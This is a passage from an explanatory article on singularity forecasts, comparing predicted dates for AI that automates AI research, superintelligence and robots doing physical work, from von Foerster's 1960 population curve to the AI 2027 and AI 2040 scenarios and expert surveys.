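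The last objection is close to the event-horizon school's view that nobody can model a superintelligence. Denain and Ho suggest starting with something easier to imagine, such as a billion AI systems, each as good as the best human experts. If these could develop molecular nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If they couldn't, a superintelligence still might, but anyone who expected it to would have to say which extra ability made the difference.

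## When do forecasters expect this, and how have earlier dates fared?

No singularity occurred by any of the best-known predicted dates that have already passed. Over the past two years, though, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve, at least at computer work. Most forecasts for AI that automates AI research now fall between 2027 and the early 2030s. Forecasts for machines that can do most physical work range from about 2030 to the next century.

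### Friday, 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), of the University of Illinois, calculated in *Doomsday* that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Models of animal populations usually assume that growth slows as numbers rise, because the animals compete. Von Foerster and colleagues supposed the reverse for people, who can communicate and so work together against nature. More people would then mean better living conditions and faster growth. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve of this kind that fitted them best:

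population = 179 billion ÷ (years left before late 2026)^0.99

This is hyperbolic growth, and the typical error was only 7 per cent over nearly two thousand years. The date had a margin of 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was a joke. The three researchers did not expect an infinite population. They warned that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, and they wanted people to have smaller families.

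| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

The formula predicted population well for more than thirty years. Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science* in 1987, and population was still ahead of the prediction in 1994, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* The growth rate had already fallen below the hyperbolic rate in the 1970s, as Sandberg recorded, but the total was still above the predicted figure and took another two decades to fall below it.

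Population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children. Women had about five on average in the early 1960s and have slightly more than two now. For most of history, more people had meant more inventions, which produced more food, which fed more people. As people became richer and better educated, having more food no longer led them to have more children.

Companies can turn extra revenue into extra chips, so a feedback loop in AI would not depend on anyone wanting children. The failure of the date predicted in 1960 is therefore poor evidence against an intelligence explosion. But von Foerster and colleagues had to extend their curve only 4 per cent beyond their data, and it still failed because one part of the loop changed.

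### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Two predictions from 1965 did not come true. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, a judgement he did not calculate from a trend. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which includes physical work.

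In his 1993 essay, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023, when the best AI systems were still far worse than experts at most difficult work. He also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. He based both predictions largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

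Kurzweil's dates also can't be judged yet. He expects that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse well enough that judges take it for a person. In 2002 he bet on this against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, under rules that give each judge two hours with every candidate. Kurzweil may well win, since language models already pass much shorter versions of the test.

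His date for the singularity, 2045, comes from the falling price of computing. He assumed that a human brain performs about 10^16 calculations a second, so all human brains together perform about 10^26. Extending the price trend, he calculated that $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations a second by the mid-2040s, and that a trillion dollars a year would then buy a billion times the capacity of the whole human race. He also expected $1,000 to buy the capacity of one brain by about 2020, but a graphics card at that price in the mid-2020s had perhaps a tenth of that capacity, and only in very low-precision arithmetic. The date is a forecast of when a certain amount of computing will be cheap, so it applies to superintelligence only if the software is ready by then.

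### AI 2027 and its revisions

Recent forecasters look more at what AI can do than at the price of chips. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain. Its AI systems automate coding early in 2027, then take over AI research, and superintelligence arrives around the end of that year. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), millions of people read it, including the US vice president.

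In the scenario, robots follow within months. According to Knowt's *AI 2027*, a set of study notes on the scenario, factories produce a million robots a month by mid-2028, counting specialized factory equipment. The robot economy doubles in about a year, then faster. The world's factories now install about 50,000 industrial robots a month, and makers ship only a few thousand humanoids. To match the scenario, total production would have to rise almost twentyfold in less than two years.

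Kokotajlo and his co-authors set the scenario's dates earlier than their median forecasts. Todd (2026) explains in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the scenario showed the outcome they thought most likely, which came earlier than the date by which they thought it had an even chance of happening. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, and by August 2025 he had moved it to the end of 2029. Some press reports presented the later dates as a retreat. According to a summary in the Longterm Wiki, Kokotajlo and two colleagues replied in January 2026 that they had never been confident that human-level AI would arrive in 2027.

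Their dates then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028. In its next review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group estimated that events were moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario.

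The second update also gives a simple calculation of the date. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He expected this gain to double every five months and thought the automated coder would arrive when engineers were 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the date in spring 2028. If the starting speedup were only 1.2 times, the date would be about a year later. If the gain doubled every ten months instead of five, it would be early 2030.

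The group tried two other methods, based on company revenue and on METR's time horizons, and got similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck by the agreement and became slightly more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three methods himself, and the AI Futures Project admits that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Other reasonable models give later dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. It also reports that changing only the parameter that controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the larger model's date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

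### Superintelligence in 2030 or 2040

In July 2026, the same group published another scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down. The agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and Rodriguez and Cox report that the group gives it, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. The date in the title is easy to misread as a 13-year slip in the group's forecast.

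But they do predict what would follow from the agreement. Economic output roughly doubles every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs. Robots would have to be doing most physical work by then.

AI Futures Project also chose the year 2030 partly for the story. Its *AI 2040* says that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within 1 to 10 years, and that the scenario needed a concrete date.

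### What larger groups expect

Surveys of AI researchers have tended to give much later dates, which depend heavily on how the question is worded. Experts surveyed in the early 2010s for Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by some point between 2040 and 2050. A much larger survey in 2023 gave a median date of 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). That was 13 years earlier than in a survey from the previous year.

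The 2023 survey asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The median for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date to the time it takes to put AI to use in the economy. But the survey asked researchers to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the difference must come mostly from the wording. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of plumbers and surgeons, while "task" makes them think of things computers already do.

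Neither question separates thinking from physical work, but answers to narrower questions suggest that the difference matters. In the first survey in this series, in 2016, researchers expected AI to match people at writing high-school essays by 2026 and at driving trucks by 2027. AI could write decent essays by the end of 2022, about three years early, but driverless trucks run on only a few routes.

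The researchers' forecast for mathematics was much less accurate. Todd reports that in December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

Todd also checked forecasts of test scores and company revenue made over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI researchers came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as most of what they expected within 6 months took between 6 and 18. Todd had also underestimated AI. He had expected it to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per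 cent in September.

Almost none of these forecasts was about physical work, where forecasters have typically expected too much. In April 2019, for example, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but it had none. Faster-than-expected progress in mathematics is therefore not a good reason to move the dates for physical work earlier.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) avoids some of this confusion by excluding physical work from its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI must outperform 90 per cent of human professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical job, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would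 agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050.

This is surprisingly late, given that the same experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2030. They also expected AI to do 3.4-hour tasks equally reliably by the end of 2026, and a model passed 3 hours before the survey closed. They may be right that software is much easier to automate than most office work. But the panel has underestimated short-term progress so often that its long-term forecasts could easily be too late as well.

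### Dates without definitions

A forecast about cognitive work can easily be repeated as a forecast about all work, as two accounts of what seems to be the same survey show. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of the participants expect machines by 2030 that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, "seemingly including robotics". AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives 2030 as the median date for AI that is better than people at every *cognitive* task.

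Some forecasts give a date without defining the event. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions every year, and counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), asks how anyone could grade this one, since the report does not define AGI.

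Anthropic was more precise in 2025, saying it expected "powerful AI", as Amodei had defined it, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that this would be clearly falsified by the middle of 2027. Redwood's own forecast was that by early 2027 AI would succeed more often than not at research-engineering tasks that take a skilled person a full working day. Even that may prove too optimistic, since OpenAI's agents completed only 35 per cent of their four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided in October.

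### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical than Kokotajlo about an early intelligence explosion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought them together in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November. They each estimated the chance of an explosion within about three years, meaning one that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it at over 50 per cent and Erdil at 10 to 20 per cent. They agreed that the difference was not huge, and that even Erdil's figure was high enough for governments to need a serious plan.

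Kokotajlo had changed his dates again. In July, his median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. In November, he thought it was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation, which presumably includes physical work, is 2040.

Erdil, though a sceptic, also predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Physical Intelligence's robots can already fold shirts, but the company has not shown that they match a person's speed. A laboratory robot might well fulfil Erdil's prediction next year, even if most robots still can't fold unfamiliar clothes in an unfamiliar house.

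Altman made a similar prediction in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that could produce novel insights, which proved correct, and that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots" able to do tasks in the real world. Erdil's prediction is a better test because it names a task and a speed. Altman's was arguably true before 2027, since Figure's robots had already loaded thousands of sheet-metal parts at BMW's factory. He also suggested that once people had built the first million humanoids by ordinary means, those robots might run the whole supply chain and build more. That would be a far more important step, but he gave no date for it.

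### The dates side by side

The table separates three events that forecasters often combine. A dash means that the forecast gives no date for that event.

| Forecast | AI that automates AI research | Superintelligence | Machines that can do most physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* scenario, April 2025 | 2027 | About the end of 2027 | – (a million robots a month by mid-2028) |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | End of 2028 | – | – |
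| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Over 50% within about three years | – |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, without a slowdown | By 2030 | 2030 | – |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, with a slowdown | – | 2040 | Mid-2030s |
| METR, simpler model | About 2032 | – | – |
| Erdil, November 2026 | – | 10–20% within about three years | 2040 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | – | – | 2047 for every task, 2116 for every occupation |
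| Bayesian Investor, 2026 | – | – | About 2030 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 does not belong in any of the columns, because an AI system could meet the institute's definition of AGI without being superintelligent or able to lift a box.

### Why the dates differ

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about how far software can improve on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil doubts that better AI researchers could keep finding large improvements with the same computing power and roughly the same real-world data. If they can't, progress will depend on building more chips and collecting more data, which takes years. Kokotajlo thinks that fully automating research will probably speed up progress a great deal, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data will then disappear fairly quickly. Published estimates of the returns to research effort are too uncertain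 to rule out either view.

Forecasters also differ over how soon capable robots would follow advanced AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks. Better AI might raise that figure quickly, but somebody would still have to build the robots. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a collection of forecasts about manual jobs, the forecaster Yann Riviere points out that replacing 7 million workers would take "a lot of robots".

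A rough calculation shows how long that might take. Suppose perfect robot software appeared tomorrow, each humanoid could cover three workers' shifts, and makers build 50,000 humanoids in 2026. Replacing 7 million workers would take about 2.3 million robots. There would be enough by 2031 if production doubled every year, or by 2029 if it quadrupled. Replacing a billion workers would take until 2038 at the slower rate or 2033 at the faster one. Shipments have recently grown almost fourfold in a year, but from a very low base, and no industry making large machines has kept up that pace for long. Conventional machines could do some of the work, and superintelligent managers might build factories faster. Even so, most physical work would probably not be automated until several years after excellent robot software arrives.

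The AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so all three events will come later than forecast if governments slow development. The group admits that some of its members had explicitly made this assumption before, while its published material implied otherwise. Governments that intervened would have some support from the field. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

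A slowdown could also change the order of events. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence comes first and then builds robots. Under the agreement in *AI 2040*, governments hold AI at about the level of the best human experts while the number of robots keeps growing, so machines take over most physical work several years before superintelligence exists.
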